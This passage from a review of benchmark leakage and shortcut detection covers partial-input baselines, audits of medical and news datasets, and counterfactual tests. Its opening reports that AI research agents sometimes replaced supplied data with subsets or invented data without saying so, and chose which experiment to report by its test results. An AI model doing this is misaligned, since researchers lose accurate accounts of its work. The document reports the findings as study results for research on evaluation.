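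Luo and colleagues looked for a narrower fault, training on test data, and did not find it in Agent Laboratory or in a second system, The AI Scientist v2. Both systems sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with invented data without disclosing it. Some of these runs exceeded the expected limit on accuracy, so exceeding the limit was a useful warning sign even though the cause was not training on test data.

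The researchers did find that the systems selected experiments based on test results. Each system runs several experiments and uses an internal score to decide which one to report. The researchers took five experiments ranked from best to worst and reversed the order of only their test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. The systems consistently gave higher internal scores to experiments with strong test results, even when their training or validation results were weak. On a benchmark with an artefact, such a system would tend to report whichever experiment had exploited it.

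Selection can begin earlier, with the choice of benchmark. The AI Scientist v2 had to pick from 20 datasets of varying difficulty. When the list included the best previous scores, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18.0% without them. A leaky benchmark also has high previous scores, so the same preference could lead a system to choose it, although Luo and colleagues did not test this.

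Some benchmark builders now plan for these risks. *NatureBench* (2026), which asks coding agents to match results from papers in *Nature*-family journals, disables web search and has a judge reject submissions that score well by invalid means. Its builders acknowledge that in a few tasks the inputs are so closely tied to the targets that an agent might get part of the answer directly from them. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, proposes two checks that perturb an analysis to see whether the agent can still tell signal from noise.

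### Language models as reviewers

A language model may help reviewers look for warning signs if it can see a project's logs and code as well as the paper. Luo and colleagues had a model judge whether projects by AI systems, working on an invented task, contained a methodological fault. It was right 51% of the time with only the finished paper, which is about chance if half the projects are faulty, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. Neither figure is a detection rate for leakage, because the test also covered selective reporting, poor choice of benchmarks and misuse of metrics. Papers by people may be easier or harder to judge than these projects.

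Auditors with access to the logs can still miss errors if the evidence is hard to find. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes a system that keeps linked records of its experiments, inserted errors into research claims and asked other AI agents to find them. These auditors did worse on the records of two other systems than on DiscoveryAgent's, partly because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. The paper also used such auditors in its own work to prevent test-set leakage and detect forbidden downloads. A benchmark team can make outside checks easier by storing each score with the code, data version and list of inputs that produced it.

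## Testing whether the auxiliary input alone predicts the label

The most direct way to find a leak is to remove the main input and test whether a model can still predict the label. If it can do so from a satellite image, a file header or a row number, a good score on the benchmark is weak evidence that a model has learned the task. Researchers call a model that receives only part of each example a partial-input baseline. It usually takes little compute, and a benchmark's builders can run it before anyone trains a model for the real task.

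### Origins in language research

The method comes from research on visual question answering, in which a model receives a picture and a question about it. According to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the builders of the VQA dataset reported scores for models given only the question. On Visual7W, a multiple-choice benchmark, models given only the question and the candidate answers were competitive with models that also had the picture.

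In natural language inference, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. For SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Their choice of words often gave the label away. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested a model that received only the hypothesis on ten datasets. On six of them, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common label, with a margin of 35 percentage points on SNLI. Researchers still use this baseline, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

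*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the standard method of choosing part of the input, cutting every training and test example down to that part, and training a new model from scratch. A new model is necessary because, in natural language inference for example, blanking the premise for a model trained on both sentences would show whether that model relies on the premise, not how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label.

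### The procedure

For a benchmark with auxiliary inputs, the test has six steps:

1. List every auxiliary input, including those that nobody meant to supply: file size, image dimensions, compression settings, download date, source, identifier, row number, and whether a value is missing.
2. Train a simple model on each input alone, and another on all of them together. Gradient-boosted trees with default settings work well for tables. For an image, start with a few measures such as brightness and sharpness, then try a small network.
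3. Fit these models on the official training set and score them on the official test set. If there is no training set, or the artefact may exist only in the test set, train on some of the test examples and score the others.
4. Compare each score with chance using a permutation test. Shuffle the test labels 999 times, score the same predictions against each shuffled version, and count how many of these scores are at least as high as the real one. If there are k, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,000.
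5. Run a negative control, in which no effect should appear. The simplest is to shuffle all the labels before training and repeat the whole procedure.
6. Measure what the main input adds, by training comparable models on the main input alone and on everything.

The models in step 2 should not be tuned, because tuning would invite the objection that the check had been optimised to fail. Toufah and colleagues used default settings in their mammography checks for this reason. In step 4, if the test set contains several images of each patient and they share a label, the labels should be shuffled between patients, because shuffling them between images would make the p-value too small.

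Step 5 mainly detects programming errors, such as a column that accidentally contains the answer. Verma (2026) ran this control in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of a fake-news dataset, and got an AUC of 0.4974 on 7,766 test articles. The standard error at chance is about 0.007 for that many articles, so the result is well within the range expected by chance.

For step 6, suppose climate alone predicts a bird's presence with an AUC of 0.75, the satellite image alone with 0.93, and both together with 0.94. Climate adds only 0.01 to the image's AUC, so a ranking on this benchmark will barely measure how well models use climate. If climate is the main input, that would be a serious fault, whether the image predicts presence through the habitat it shows or through a tint.

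### How high a score needs explaining

The AUC of a useless input varies around 0.5 by luck. With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, and no ties, its standard error is

SE = √[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)]

For 200 positives and 800 negatives, as in the constructed example of 1,000 sites, this is √(1,001 / 1,920,000) = 0.023. A useless input will exceed 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.023 = 0.545 only about 2.5% of the time, so a value above 0.545 needs an explanation. The limit depends strongly on the size of the test set:

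| Positives | Negatives | Standard error at chance | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.073 | 0.642 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.023 | 0.545 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.007 | 0.514 |

The limit also depends on how many inputs the builder tests. With ten independent, useless inputs, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.545 is 1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22%. Raising the limit to 0.564 brings that chance back to about 2.5%. An AUC far below 0.5 is also worth investigating, because it suggests that the input predicts the label in both sets but in opposite directions.

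A score above the limit is unlikely to be luck, but it may be too small to matter. With 10,000 test examples, an input that scores 0.52 is clearly informative but probably harmless. A builder therefore also needs a rule for how high a score has to be to matter.

### An acceptance gate for mammograms

Toufah and colleagues set that rule as a stopping limit of 0.60 in their November 2026 audit of six mammography datasets. They call their checks an acceptance gate. The checks on image size, texture, source and identifier order can each stop a study. A fifth check uses a single patient characteristic, such as age, but never stops a study, because a link between age and cancer may be a fact about the patients.

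In CMMD, the Chinese mammography database whose two parts differ in their share of cancers, age alone predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.683. An AUC of 0.68 from a network on the same data is therefore not enough to show that the network uses the mammogram.

The table gives results for the datasets other than KAU-BCMD, whose image sizes gave away the label almost completely.

| Dataset | Input | AUC | Outcome |
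|---|---|---|---|
| CMMD, both parts | texture | 0.628 | stop |
| CMMD, both parts | age | 0.683 | context only |
| CBIS-DDSM, calcifications | image size | 0.688 | stop |
| CBIS-DDSM, masses | image size | 0.635 | stop |
| CBIS-DDSM, combined | image size | 0.654 | stop |
| VinDr-Mammo, 60% of the images | image size | 0.573 | pass |
| INbreast | image size | 0.486 | pass |
| M-SYNTH, simulated images | 15 image measures | 0.507 | pass |

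A stop is meant to prompt an investigation. The texture score for CMMD was only slightly above the limit, but it led the team to investigate and find the leak through the source.

The result for CBIS-DDSM is less certain. The scores in the table are averages over 20 random splits, and Toufah and colleagues decided to judge the datasets by these averages only after seeing the results. On the official splits, image size scored 0.588 for masses and 0.563 for calcifications, both below the limit. Their copy had only 37 of the official test images for calcifications, so the standard error there is at least 0.096 and the score is nearly uninformative. For masses there were 361 test images, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 if we treat the images as independent, so the score is almost three standard errors above chance. The cause may be innocent, since the images are scanned films cropped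 to the breast and their size may partly reflect breast size.

Toufah and colleagues give two reasons for setting the limit at 0.60. First, in checks that came out near chance, the standard deviation over repeated splits was at most 0.022, which puts 0.60 more than four standard deviations above 0.5. This overstates the margin, because repeated splits reuse the same images and vary less than new samples would. Second, they point out that 0.60 corresponds to a small difference between the classes, about 0.36 standard deviations if the feature follows a bell curve in both. The choice of limit matters for borderline datasets but not for the worst ones. Of 24 results, 16 would have failed at 0.55, 14 failed at 0.60, and 10 would have failed at 0.70. KAU-BCMD and the combined CMMD fail at every limit the team tried.

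A simple model can also underestimate a leak. In the public archive of KAU-BCMD, a lookup table of exact image sizes perfectly separates suspicious images from negatives, but a classifier using image size had an AUC below 1 because of a single patient. This patient's four suspicious images were 1,282 pixels wide, while suspicious images were usually 1,267 pixels wide and many negatives were 1,284. Whenever the patient was in the test fold, the training data had no images of that width, and the classifier ranked the four images with the negatives.

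### File headers of brain scans

A high score for the auxiliary input alone is easier to judge next to the scores of full models. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, October 2026) makes this comparison for public collections of brain scans. The most widely used of these, the Nickparvar collection, has 5,600 training images and 1,600 test images in four classes, three for types of tumour and one for no tumour.

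The team trained gradient-boosted trees on file size, pixel dimensions, aspect ratio, bytes per pixel, colour mode and JPEG quantisation tables, none of which describes the brain. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class that a model classifies correctly, averaged over the classes.

| Model | Tumour or no tumour | Four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.250 |
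| File properties | 0.959 | 0.652 |
| File properties and overall brightness measures | 0.966 | 0.830 |
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.967 | 0.874 |
| ConvNeXt-T, the best network | 0.989 | 0.950 |

The person who assembled the collection took the images without tumours from one source and those with tumours from others. The file properties identify the source, which nearly determines whether an image shows a tumour, but they are much less helpful for telling one type of tumour from another. The four-class task is therefore more informative for comparing networks on this collection, although networks can also detect traces of the source that overall brightness does not capture.

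The networks received only pixels resized to a common format, so they could not read the file properties. The score of 0.959 therefore measures how much the source reveals about the label, not whether ResNet-50 used the source. Vangala and colleagues also made heat maps, in which about 28% of the evidence for predictions lay outside the brain. This is consistent with a network that uses traces of the source, but heat maps alone cannot establish that the network does so.

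As a negative control, the team used a collection of children's chest X-rays in which they had found no duplicates. Predictions from the file properties scored 0.496 on the official test set, which is chance, but 0.992 in cross-validation within the training set. The training files contain a strong artefact that does not carry over to the test files. A network that learned it would probably do worse on the test set, so a builder who had run only the cross-validation would have wrongly concluded that test scores were inflated.

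The test files could still contain artefacts despite the score of 0.496. If they all resemble one class of training files, the trees will put nearly all of them in that class and score about 0.5, even if the two classes of test files differ in some other way. Training on part of the test set and scoring the rest would settle this, but Vangala and colleagues do not report that check.

They recommend that every paper on such a benchmark report a score for the file header alone.

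### A subject field that identifies fake news

When a partial-input baseline finds a leak, deleting the input may not be enough, as Verma's audit of September 2026 shows. The audited dataset has 21,417 real articles, nearly all marked as coming from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Each record also has a subject field, which contains one of two values for real articles, such as "worldnews", and one of six others for fake articles. A model given only this field had an F1 of 1.000 on held-out articles.

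Without the field, a simple model that used the title and text still reached an F1 of 0.9935. Verma then removed duplicate articles and the word "Reuters", which appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. F1 fell only to 0.9814. Also deleting the 1,000 most informative single words lowered it to 0.926.

The remaining clues came from house style. Words like "said" and the names of weekdays indicated real articles, while "video" and "featured image" indicated fake ones. Almost everything else in the text, like the subject field, showed that the two classes came from different publishers.

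Verma next trained models on some subjects and tested them on others, keeping the original share of fake articles. The best simple model's F1 fell from 0.991 on the ordinary test set to 0.943 on new subjects. DistilBERT, a larger pretrained language model, did better on the ordinary test set but much worse on new subjects, falling from 0.999 to 0.689. On a separate dataset of fact-checked political statements, all the models had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.57. Some of that drop may come from length, since the statements average 18 words and the articles more than 400.

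### When the benchmark has only a test set

Many benchmarks for large models contain only test questions, so they have no official training set to train a baseline on. The usual substitute is a blind test, in which an existing model gets the question without the image or data it refers to.

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DSGym*, gave AI agents questions meant to be answered by analysing data files, but withheld the files. Performance fell on average by only 40.5% on the QRData benchmark and 44.4% on DiscoveryBench. The agents may have remembered the answers, known the subject or guessed well. The team then removed every question that at least three of five models answered correctly without the files. This rule also removes some sound questions, because if five models guess independently on a question with four options, at least three will be right about 10% of the time.

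A blind test measures what a model can already answer. Brown and colleagues argue that designers should also test what a model could learn from patterns in the test set, because people may later train models on similar questions. Their title, which they call deliberately provocative, proposes a way to check a benchmark before release, not a way to train the models it will compare.

One test divides the questions at random into five parts and fine-tunes a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text and correct answers of four. The model then answers the fifth part without images, and the procedure repeats until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it. This bias score is the probability the model gives to the correct option for a multiple-choice question, and a measure of how close its answer is to the correct one for a numerical question. Subtracting the model's average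 score before fine-tuning from its average afterward shows how much it learned from the other questions.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The largest gains are on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose designers generated questions from templates. VSI-Bench asks about videos of rooms, and the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, 64 of the questions about which of two objects is closer include books as an option, and "books" is the answer to 60 of them.

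MMStar served as a control because its designers selected questions that require the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5). Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on that part of VSI-Bench. A blind test alone would not have shown this difference. On MMMU, which tests academic knowledge, training did not help, but GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, probably from knowledge it already had.

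Some of these patterns come from questions about the same scene. Brown and colleagues also used a random forest, which is quicker to train and shows which features matter. It scored 43.0 on VSI-Bench when the questions were split into parts at random, but 38.8 when all questions about a scene were kept in the same part. The language model's gain hardly changed, going from 17.9 to 17.0.

The check can itself leak labels if its features depend on the answer being predicted. For the random forest, the team computed features such as the average size of a dishwasher from the answers in the training parts, and excluded any that depended on the answer to the question being scored. This can be tested by shuffling the held-out part's labels and recomputing its features, which should not change.

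### Pruning the questions that a blind model can answer

A bias score for each question also helps designers choose which ones to rewrite or remove. Brown and colleagues' pruning procedure removes a batch of questions with the highest scores, retrains the blind model on the rest and scores them again. It stops when it has removed a set number of questions or when no remaining score exceeds a limit. Retraining is necessary because each removal changes the patterns in the remaining questions. For instance, if a designer removes many questions with the answer "2", "3" may become the best guess.

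They built the released benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with handwritten filters instead of this automatic procedure. The filters used answer statistics for each question type and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. They evaluated the result with a video model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 similar questions from other scenes. The model scored 57.1 with the video and 44.7 without it on the original benchmark, compared with 48.7 and 32.0 on the reduced one.

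Removing questions that are easy to guess should lower the blind score, so the comparison with random removal is more informative. Removing these questions widened the gap between the scores with and without video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number at random left it at 12.4 on average. Automatic pruning within each type of question, at the same rate, produced gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 points. The gap barely changed for models whose blind scores were already low.

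The team also pruned MMMU, where they had found little to learn. Removing 100 questions raised another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 points from 1,000 random removals. This is a weak control, because the same model's gap also hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

Pruning changed what VSI-Bench measures, because the filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore offer the reduced version as a separate benchmark, not a replacement. They did not repeat their blind training on it, so pruning may have introduced new patterns that they did not detect.

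### Utility and detectability

For a property that the model does not receive directly, such as the year of a photograph, predicting the label is only half of the problem. The model must also be able to recover the property from its main input. G-AUDIT, a method that Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, introduced, measures both parts. Let A be the property, Y the label and X the main input:

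utility = I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

detectability = I(A; Â)

Here Â is a model's cross-validated prediction of A from X alone. Utility is how much information the property contains about the label, and detectability is how much information about the property the model could extract from X. Drenkow and colleagues rescale both to account for chance and the number of categories. In the 1,000-site example, the utility of image sharpness would be 0.49 bits before rescaling.

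Measuring detectability needs care when the label affects the picture, as a disease does. If most melanoma pictures came from one year, a network could recognise melanoma and infer the year from that. Drenkow and colleagues prevent this by training a separate model for each class, so the disease cannot help predict the year.

They applied the method to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label.

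| Property | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, height and width are the greatest risks because they score highest on both measures. They are probably proxies for the clinic or the camera. The network could recover the original height and width even though the team resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels. Skin colour is moderately easy to detect but has no utility here, so it could not serve as a shortcut to the label by itself.

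To see how a utility of 0.05 might affect AUC, the team added an artificial mark to the pictures, varied how often it agreed with the label in training, and reversed the relationship in the test pictures. For a mark with about the same utility as the year, AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since a real property is more likely to become uninformative in a new clinic than to reverse.

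The method's forerunner, *Data AUDIT* (2023), gives some evidence that detectability is worth measuring separately. Among artificial properties with equal utility, those easier to detect caused larger drops in AUC, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80.

G-AUDIT only covers recorded properties. The team excluded images with missing values from the skin-lesion audit, so it could not have found a leak through missing values. They kept such cases in their audit of intensive-care records, and many of the most detectable properties there were missing values.

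### High scores without a leak

A partial-input baseline can score well because the auxiliary input contains legitimate information. Age predicts cancer in CMMD, and a satellite image that shows a reed bed should predict a reed-dwelling bird. The score alone doesn't show whether the baseline used information like this or an artifact such as a tint. The builder has to find out which features the baseline used and check whether they would exist in the same form before anyone knew the label.

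A high score from a model that sees only the auxiliary input also does not prove that a full model relies on that input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI. A model given only the hypothesis reached 70% accuracy there, and one given both sentences reached 91%. They selected examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly. For 300 of these, they rewrote the premise to change the correct label and kept the hypothesis the same. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer after the rewrite. The full model, which had not trained on any rewritten examples, gave the new correct answer in about 73% of cases.

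The full model's accuracy was much lower, at 42%, when the new premise turned a "neutral" pair into one where the hypothesis followed. The model had thus learned to use the premise, but the hypothesis may still have misled it in some cases.

### Leaks that need both inputs

A low score can also be misleading, because an auxiliary input may reveal the label only when combined with the main input. Suppose a team downloads climate data and satellite images for 1,000 sites in two batches, and the processing changes slightly between batches. The team downloads both inputs in the same batch for every presence, but a scripting error puts them in different batches for every absence.

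| Climate data | Satellite image | Presences | Absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | Batch 1 | 250 | 0 |
| Batch 2 | Batch 2 | 250 | 0 |
| Batch 1 | Batch 2 | 0 | 250 |
| Batch 2 | Batch 1 | 0 | 250 |

Half of the images in each batch belong to presences, so the image batch alone has an AUC of 0.5. The same is true of the climate batch. A model with both inputs can classify every site correctly by checking whether the batches match. This pattern is called "exclusive or", or XOR. In the notation used for the excess, the baseline estimates I(Y; A), which is zero, but the damage depends on I(Y; A | C), which is one bit.

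Feng and colleagues built a similar leak into SNLI by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The two words together identified the label, but neither did alone. A model given both sentences could therefore score perfectly, while a model given only one could not use the code.

Feng and colleagues also looked for such a pattern in the original SNLI. A model given only the hypothesis was 70.1% accurate. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the extra word solved about 15% of the examples the first model got wrong. Feng and colleagues count this gain as an artefact because they consider the noun useless to a person. That is debatable, because a single noun can give some information about the scene.

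A builder can find some of these combinations by also giving the simple model the main input's file properties, such as its batch, date and size, but not its content. If that model predicts the label, it cannot have done so by solving the task. The model must be able to use combinations of properties. In the example above, logistic regression on the two batch numbers would do no better than chance, and even decision trees may do poorly, because neither number is useful for the first split. Adding a column that records whether the two batches match lets any model use the leak.

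## Changing the auxiliary input and watching the prediction

A partial-input baseline can show that an auxiliary input gives away the label, but not whether a particular model uses that input. A researcher can test this by changing the input and checking whether the predictions change. If a bird model makes the same predictions after the researcher gives every site another site's satellite image, the model does not use the images.

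### Five ways to change the input

Blanking, which replaces every satellite image with, for example, a grey square, takes the least effort. Shuffling gives each example the auxiliary input of another random example. Swapping gives every presence an image from an absence, and vice versa. These three need only the trained model and a labelled test set. Editing a single property, such as sharpness, takes more effort because the researcher has to choose the property and change it without altering anything else. Retraining the model without the auxiliary input usually takes the most effort.

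In the constructed example of 1,000 sites, 190 of the 200 presences and 40 of the 800 absences had sharp images. The table shows the expected results for a model that has learned only the rule "sharp means present" and treats a grey square like a blurred image.

| Images at test time | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 0.95 |
| Blank | 80% | 0.50 |
| Shuffled | 66% | 0.50 |
| Swapped between labels | 5% | 0.05 |

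Accuracy is still 80% after blanking because the model predicts absence at every site, so AUC is the better measure. Swapping also shows whether the model follows the image or merely predicts poorly on odd combinations of inputs. Its AUC will fall below 0.5 if it follows the image, but should only fall towards 0.5 if the combinations are the problem.

Swapping images cannot show which feature the model uses, because a swap would also change the predictions of a model that recognises reed beds. To test whether the model relies on sharpness, the researcher can blur the sharp images until they match the rest. A model that relies on sharpness will then predict absence at almost every site. The predictions of a model that recognises reed beds should change less, unless it needs fine detail. A control edit of similar size, such as a slight change in brightness, shows how much the predictions change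 after any edit to the image.

Retraining measures how well a model can do the task without the input. A lower score may mean the model lost a leak or useful habitat information, and an unchanged score may mean another input carries the same information. Scores also vary between training runs, so one retrained model is not enough.

Blanking is the easiest procedure to misread, because a model that had an image for every training site was not trained on any grey squares, and its response to one may be arbitrary. The fall in score then combines the loss of information with the effect of a strange input. Shuffling at least gives the model ordinary images, although some will be oddly paired with the other inputs, such as a reed bed with a desert climate. Shuffling only among sites with similar climates avoids most of these mismatches.

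### Captions that give away the size of a polyp

A November 2026 study of medical images, *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, shows how much the choice of procedure matters. Nataraj, Das and colleagues examined models that take an image and a caption and outline the diseased area. A typical caption for a colonoscopy image is "one small pink circle polyp, located in right of the image". The captions' creators computed the count, size and location from the mask, which is the annotated outline the benchmark uses to score the model. "Small" means that the mask covers less than 8% of the image, "medium" 8% to 30%, and "large" at least 30%. The colour and shape words came from software that answers questions about the image. For chest X-rays, annotators wrote the captions and listed the affected lung zones in them.

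The team tested two published models, MedCLIPSeg on seven test sets and RecLMIS on chest X-rays only. They ran each image with its own caption, with another image's caption, and with the blank caption "a medical image". They also deleted single attributes in the caption, kept only one, or set one to a chosen value.

The scores below are Dice coefficients on a scale from 0 to 100. The Dice coefficient is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the sum of the two areas. "Extent" means the size word or the list of lung zones. The caption's benefit is how much it raises the score over a blank caption. The last two columns give the share of that benefit the model keeps with only the extent, and the share it loses without the extent.

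| Test set | Blank caption | Another image's | Own caption | Kept with only extent | Lost without extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-SEG (colonoscopy) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 90.2 | 88% | 52% |
| CVC-ClinicDB (colonoscopy) | 69.9 | 76.1 | 80.8 | 84% | 67% |
| CVC-300 (colonoscopy) | 65.3 | 79.5 | 80.8 | 86% | 67% |
| BKAI-IGH (colonoscopy) | 54.6 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 92% | 77% |
| CVC-ColonDB (colonoscopy) | 59.2 | 61.0 | 71.9 | 98% | 68% |
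| BUSI (breast ultrasound) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 85.7 | 31% | 57% |
| QaTa-COV19 (chest X-ray) | 60.2 | 70.7 | 83.4 | 91% | 63% |
| QaTa-COV19, RecLMIS | 70.5 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 88% | 58% |

On CVC-300, blanking the caption lowers MedCLIPSeg's score by 15.5 points, but using another image's caption lowers it by only 1.4. In the four colonoscopy sets from centres outside its training data, the model marked on average 12.3% of the image as polyp with a blank caption and 5.7% with another image's caption, compared with a true figure of 6.8%. Much of the loss from blanking therefore came from the model marking too much of the image, which almost any ordinary caption would correct. Over all five colonoscopy sets, another image's caption recovered 39.7% of the benefit that the image's own caption has over a blank one, although the interval is 4.9% to 58.6% when frames from the same video stay together.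 On breast ultrasound, another image's caption was worse than a blank one, because 13 of the 78 test images show no lesion and a wrong caption may describe one.

In the colonoscopy captions, the models used little besides the size word. Deleting the location removed 11.3% of the benefit, deleting the count removed none, and replacing "polyp" with "rock" changed the score by only 0.22 points. Changing the size word from "small" to "medium" roughly doubled the average area the models marked, and "large" roughly doubled it again. On breast ultrasound, 30 of the 65 captions for images with lesions also name the diagnosis, and size and diagnosis together recovered 69.7% of the benefit.

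To find out where this behaviour came from, Nataraj and colleagues retrained MedCLIPSeg three times on each edited version of the captions. The table compares these models with ones retrained on the full captions. Its last column gives the difference in Dice when both kinds of model receive a blank caption.

| Training data | Benefit kept after training without extent | Benefit kept after training with only extent | Gain with a blank caption after training without extent |
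|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 37.4% | 89.7% | +2.4 |
| Breast ultrasound | 39.1% | 49.9% | +8.4 |
| Chest X-ray | 9.0% | 91.0% | +11.3 |

Models trained without the extent did not use it at test time and segmented better from the image alone. A model that gets the extent from the caption apparently learns less about estimating it from the image. The difference is not explained by some models being unfamiliar with blank captions. Colonoscopy models trained on other images' captions were not trained on blank ones either, yet when tested with a blank caption they scored 3.1 points higher than models trained on the correct captions.

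The percentages for training with only the extent are less certain than they look. For both colonoscopy and chest X-ray, only six of the nine pairings of individual runs reached the 75% threshold the team had set in advance.

### Masking the text in ArtifactLinker

A team can also remove suspicious information in stages. *ArtifactLinker* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) did this with descriptions of models and datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. The tasks included predicting which models have results on which datasets and predicting the scores. A model's description might give away part of the answer by naming a dataset or mentioning a leaderboard position.

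The team removed scores from all the descriptions. They then masked dataset names, then task types, and finally names that identify a model or dataset, along with leaderboard phrases. They tested five graph neural networks, which learn from the links between models, datasets, papers and code. From the lightest masking to the heaviest, average precision for predicting links changed by −0.003 to +0.017. Predictions of scores were also stable.

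Language models that relied on the text did worse with more masking. Between the second level and the last, their average precision fell from 0.820 to 0.738, and their Matthews correlation, which measures agreement between yes-or-no predictions and the truth, fell from 0.615 to 0.419. Yu and colleagues say this confirms that the text can contain shortcuts. That is plausible, but the masking also removed legitimate clues. A translation model is likely to have results on translation datasets, so hiding the task type makes prediction harder even for a language model that takes no shortcut.

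The graph networks did use the text, since starting them with representations of the descriptions instead of random numbers raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.49 to 0.66. They seem to have used parts of the text that the masking left in place. Their stability under masking does not rule out a leak through the links, which the masking did not change.

### Attribution maps and COVID-19 X-rays

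Researchers need to suspect a particular feature before they can edit it, and they often look for one with attribution maps, which are heat maps of the important pixels. The best-known success is a study of COVID-19 detectors by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their detectors, like several published ones, learned from positive and negative chest X-rays that came from different collections. The 408 positives came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and the negatives came from a single American hospital. The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

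The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also highlighted the image edges and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues then trained another network to make negative X-rays look positive, and positive ones negative. This network changed the lungs, but often changed the letters and edges too.

Neither result proved that the detectors used the letters, so the team swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The detector's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image (13.85 in log-odds) and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image (5.63). As a negative control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only about four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to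 be in positive images, also raised the odds of COVID-19.

Testing on outside data would not have found every shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from both the original hospitals and new ones. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both sets of images, a detector can use it and still score well on the outside data.

A single map may also miss a shortcut that the model uses on other pictures. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, the study that found copyright tags in horse pictures, therefore grouped similar maps. A cluster of maps that highlight the bottom left corner suggests a strategy the model uses on many pictures, and a person can inspect a few of them. Nobody has to guess the shortcut in advance, but *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that the method provides no statistical test for a whole dataset.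 That paper instead ranks blocks of the image by importance and compares the rankings of three models with permutation tests. Fixed blocks suit a tag that stays in one place. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises maps over meaningful regions instead, which suits shortcuts that move around.

### When maps mislead

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation maps help someone who doesn't already suspect a particular spurious signal. They trained some models to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and confirmed that other models did not rely on these signals. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee arthritis and recognising dog breeds.

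When a picture contained the tag, the maps highlighted it, but often they did so even for models that did not rely on it. The team measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one showing only the tag, on a scale where anything above 0.75 is high. For dog breeds, four types of map averaged 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that did not. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

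In one study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a model on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the faulty models a median rating of 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. Among those who had been warned, only one kind of explanation, TCAV, led people to reject the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly predictions depend on a concept that the user names, so it also requires the user to suspect a particular shortcut first.

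In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of false alarms. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three sets of pictures. One had a faint watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, another had it on half of each, and the third had none. The AUC of the networks trained on the first set fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class, which shows that they had learned the shortcut.

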